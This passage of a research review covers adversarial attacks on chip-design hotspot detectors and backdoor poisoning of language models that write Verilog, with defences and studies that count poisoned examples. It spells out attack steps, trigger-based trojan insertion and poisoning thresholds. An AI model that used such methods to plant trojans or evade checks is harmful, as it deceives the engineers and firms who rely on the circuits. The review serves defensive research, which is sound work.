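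The clips showed vias, the vertical connections between two layers of metal, surrounded by sub-resolution assist features. These are shapes on the photomask that are too small to print but change the light reaching the wafer so that nearby vias print closer to their intended form. Layouts contain many of them, so a few more look normal. Liu and colleagues left the vias alone, since moving them could change the circuit, and added assist features 40 nm wide and up to 90 nm long. Each had to be at least 40 nm from other assist features and at least 100 nm from any via.

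A vendor with full knowledge of the network can choose the shapes as follows:

1. Calculate how strongly a small increase in each pixel's value would lower the network's hotspot probability.
2. Add up these effects over every legal shape in every legal position, and shortlist the 180 most promising.
3. Try each of the 180 on the network and keep the one that lowers the probability most. This step is necessary because the first calculation holds only for small changes, whereas a new shape switches its pixels from 0 to 1.
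4. Repeat until the network labels the clip "non-hotspot" or the clip has 20 new shapes.

A vendor who can only submit clips and read the resulting probabilities has to try every legal shape in every position. That took 15 to 40 times as long, up to about 11 minutes per clip.

| Network | Vendor's access | Hotspots the network then passed | Passed and still hotspots in simulation | Area changed |
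|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | Full knowledge | 99.7% | About 84% | 0.3% |
| 9 layers | Queries only | 99.7% | About 86% | 0.3% |
| 15 layers | Full knowledge | 85.5% | About 66% | 0.5% |
| 15 layers | Queries only | 93.3% | About 73% | 0.5% |

The lower percentages are the better measure of the threat because assist features are meant to improve printing, and in 13 to 23 per cent of the clips that fooled a network, the additions had removed the defect. The vendor with less knowledge did at least as well because it searched exhaustively, whereas a shortlist of 180 positions can leave out good ones.

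None of the altered clips that fooled the 9-layer network fooled the 15-layer one, and only 10.5 per cent fooled a third network with 13 layers, so the vendor would probably need access to the buyer's own detector or to the same commercial product. Poisoning a training set depends less on which detector the buyer uses, since the NYU group's trigger worked on every type of network trained on the doctored clips.

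Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial retraining as a defence. They ran the full-knowledge attack on hotspots from the training set, simulated the results and kept the 1,725 clips that were still hotspots. They added these clips to the training data, labelled as hotspots, retrained the 9-layer network, and then repeated the procedure. The share of hotspots that the attack could disguise fell from 99.7 per cent to 73.6 per cent after the first round and to 37.2 per cent after the second. Accuracy on ordinary clips did not change.

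More than a third of the attacks still worked, even though the test used the same search method that produced the new training clips. Liu and colleagues expected some protection against other methods but could not guarantee it.

### Were the detectors good enough to trust?

Even without an attack, both networks in the vendor study correctly labelled only about 72 per cent of hotspots and 72 per cent of non-hotspots, so a firm would have had little reason to rely on either. To test whether a better detector would resist attack, Liu and colleagues trained one on part of the 2012 competition benchmark. It caught 92.7 per cent of hotspots, but a query-only attack that added small metal shapes still disguised 127 of 164, or 77.4 per cent.

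It is unknown how many of the 127 clips were still hotspots, because the benchmark doesn't include the simulation settings needed to check. The changes covered 2.1 per cent of each clip on average. Liu and colleagues thought changes that small were unlikely to have repaired the layouts, but the assist features covered at most a quarter as much area and still repaired a fair number.

A high score on that benchmark may also be a poor guide to performance in real use. Reddy, Madkour and Makris, in *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection* (2019), showed that the benchmark was easy. They measured the density of metal in each clip and gave the results to a support vector machine, a standard method much simpler than a deep network. It detected 98 per cent of the hotspots with almost no false alarms, about as well as three published deep networks. The test hotspots closely resembled the training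 hotspots, so a detector could succeed without recognising anything new.

Reddy and colleagues then built two harder test sets and tried two versions of the network design the NYU group used. On the first set, the networks caught 68 and 77 per cent of hotspots, but only 14 and 1 per cent of the 164 hotspots unlike anything in the training data. Their false-alarm rate on this set was 2 to 4 per cent. The second set consisted of patterns very similar to known hotspots, about half of them harmless, and both networks raised false alarms on roughly 97 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers chose these patterns for their difficulty, so that figure does not describe an ordinary layout.

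A new kind of hotspot would often get past such a detector without any sabotage. The attacks matter most when a detector is good enough for a firm to stop simulating the clips it passes, and the NYU experiments are weaker evidence about detectors of that quality. The NYU poisoning clips all came from one circuit design, so the test clips there may also have resembled the training clips.

Reddy and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding simulated variants of known hotspots to the training data. The false-alarm rate on the second set fell to 21 per cent, but the share of hotspots caught also fell, from 99 to 89 per cent. Pan and colleagues later developed a training method that makes a detector's output change less abruptly when the layout changes slightly. It cut the average success rate of full-knowledge attacks by 53.9 per cent compared with an unprotected detector.

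Sun and colleagues, whose detector maps the defect before it gives a label, found another possible warning sign. Their network wrongly passed one hotspot, but a heat map of the most influential parts of the image still highlighted the defect. They suggest simulating a clip when the heat map and the label disagree. The network is fast enough to leave time for some extra simulation, taking 4.69 milliseconds per clip compared with about 3.8 seconds for the simulator. They give only one example, though, and it did not involve an attack.

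### Other predictions in chip design

Neural networks also predict whether a chip's wires will fit in the available space (routability) and where the finished wiring will break the design rules. In 2020, Liu and colleagues called the robustness of these predictors an open question. They expected that small, legitimate-looking changes could fool other chip-design tools, but they tested only hotspot detection.

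Clean-label poisoning seems possible in principle for tools that predict routing and design-rule results. Their labels come from running the actual routing and checking software, so a designer could contribute correctly labelled but unrepresentative examples, as in the hotspot attack. The damage would probably be smaller than from a missed hotspot, which can reach the factory. The firm still has to route the wires and run the design rule check before manufacture, so it would usually catch a wrong prediction after losing some time.

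### Language models that write circuits

Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and software converts the description into logic gates. Language models can write Verilog from a request in plain English. Developers often fine-tune them for this, which means training them further on examples of requests and matching circuits. Many of these examples come from public code repositories.

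In *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) review the resulting risks. (Karri also co-wrote the hotspot papers.) They describe RTL-Breaker, a demonstration in which doctored fine-tuning examples made a model write flawed circuits when a request contained a trigger. Some contained a hardware trojan (hidden malicious circuitry). Others just performed worse, for example by using a slow type of adder instead of a fast one. A slow adder still produces correct sums, so it passes a test that only compares outputs with expected values.

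In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on data in which 5 per cent of the examples were doctored. They used three kinds of trigger. The models inserted a trojan in response to about 89 per cent of the requests that contained a trigger. The trojan did not affect the circuit's normal outputs, and the poisoned models passed functional tests about as often as clean ones.

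Their defence requires no access to the training data. It assumes that the trigger lies in wording that doesn't specify what the circuit must do. A small separate model reduces the request to its functional requirements, and the main model then scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. If F is the score from the full request and R the score from the reduced one, the final score is

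R + e^(−βD) · (F − R)

D measures how far the two sets of scores differ across the whole vocabulary, and β, normally 1.5, sets the strength of the defence. The full request keeps 86 per cent of its extra influence when D is 0.1 but only 5 per cent when D is 2, where the output depends almost entirely on the functional requirements.

The defence reduced the average attack success rate to under 3 per cent on both sets of test problems. The best of the competing defences, which reworded the request or deleted suspicious words, left it at 24 per cent on one set and 12 per cent on the other. Models with the defence solved at least as many problems as clean models without it. The main drawback is that the model has to process two versions of the request, but it took only about 1.5 seconds to produce 512 tokens on one graphics card.

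Yang, Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that no trigger can push the scores beyond a fixed limit. The proof treats D as equal to the trigger's push, but D is an average over the vocabulary and would rise much less if the trigger pushed only a few tokens. The limit is therefore not guaranteed. They acknowledge that a trigger disguised as a functional requirement might survive, but they did not measure how often. Ignoring the written request and working only from the circuit's list of inputs and outputs removed every trigger, but the share of problems that one model solved fell from 46 to 17 per cent. For safety-critical chips, they recommend adding formal verification and a search for trojans after the code has become a circuit.

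The hotspot saboteur needs access to the firm's training data and later to its layouts, but someone who poisons a public code repository needs neither. The trigger is wording in a request, which an honest engineer might type by chance. The training examples are less truthful than doctored layout clips, because they present a flawed circuit as a good answer, but they are harder to check. Simulation can show whether a layout clip is a hotspot, whereas a functional test can't show that a circuit contains nothing extra.

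### Counting poisoned examples

The main evidence that the percentage of poisoned data can be a misleading measure is the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Its finding about models trained from scratch also held for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model with eight billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

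Yang, Hu and colleagues had about 12,000 training examples of circuit code, so their lowest poisoning rate, 1 per cent, was about 120 examples. They tested only one model at that rate, and the attack worked 46 per cent of the time. They used only one dataset size, so their results can't show whether 120 poisoned examples would work as well in a larger dataset.

Later studies support measuring poisoning by the number of examples rather than their share of the data, but they do not agree on one threshold. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs testing a backdoor that makes a model misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common only from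 about 1,000.

More complex backdoors may need far more poisoned data. In its account of the 2025 study, Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for complex aims such as inserting flaws into code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some support to that caution. With roughly 500,000 poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion (0.0005 per cent), a more complex backdoor fired on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts, whereas 250 documents totalling about 420,000 tokens were enough to make models produce gibberish in the 2025 study. The newer result comes from a single training run at each poisoning rate, so it is weak evidence about where the threshold lies.

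For a firm that collects circuit code, limiting the number of examples from each contributor would be more useful than limiting each contributor's share of the total, because a percentage limit allows more poisoned examples as the collection grows.
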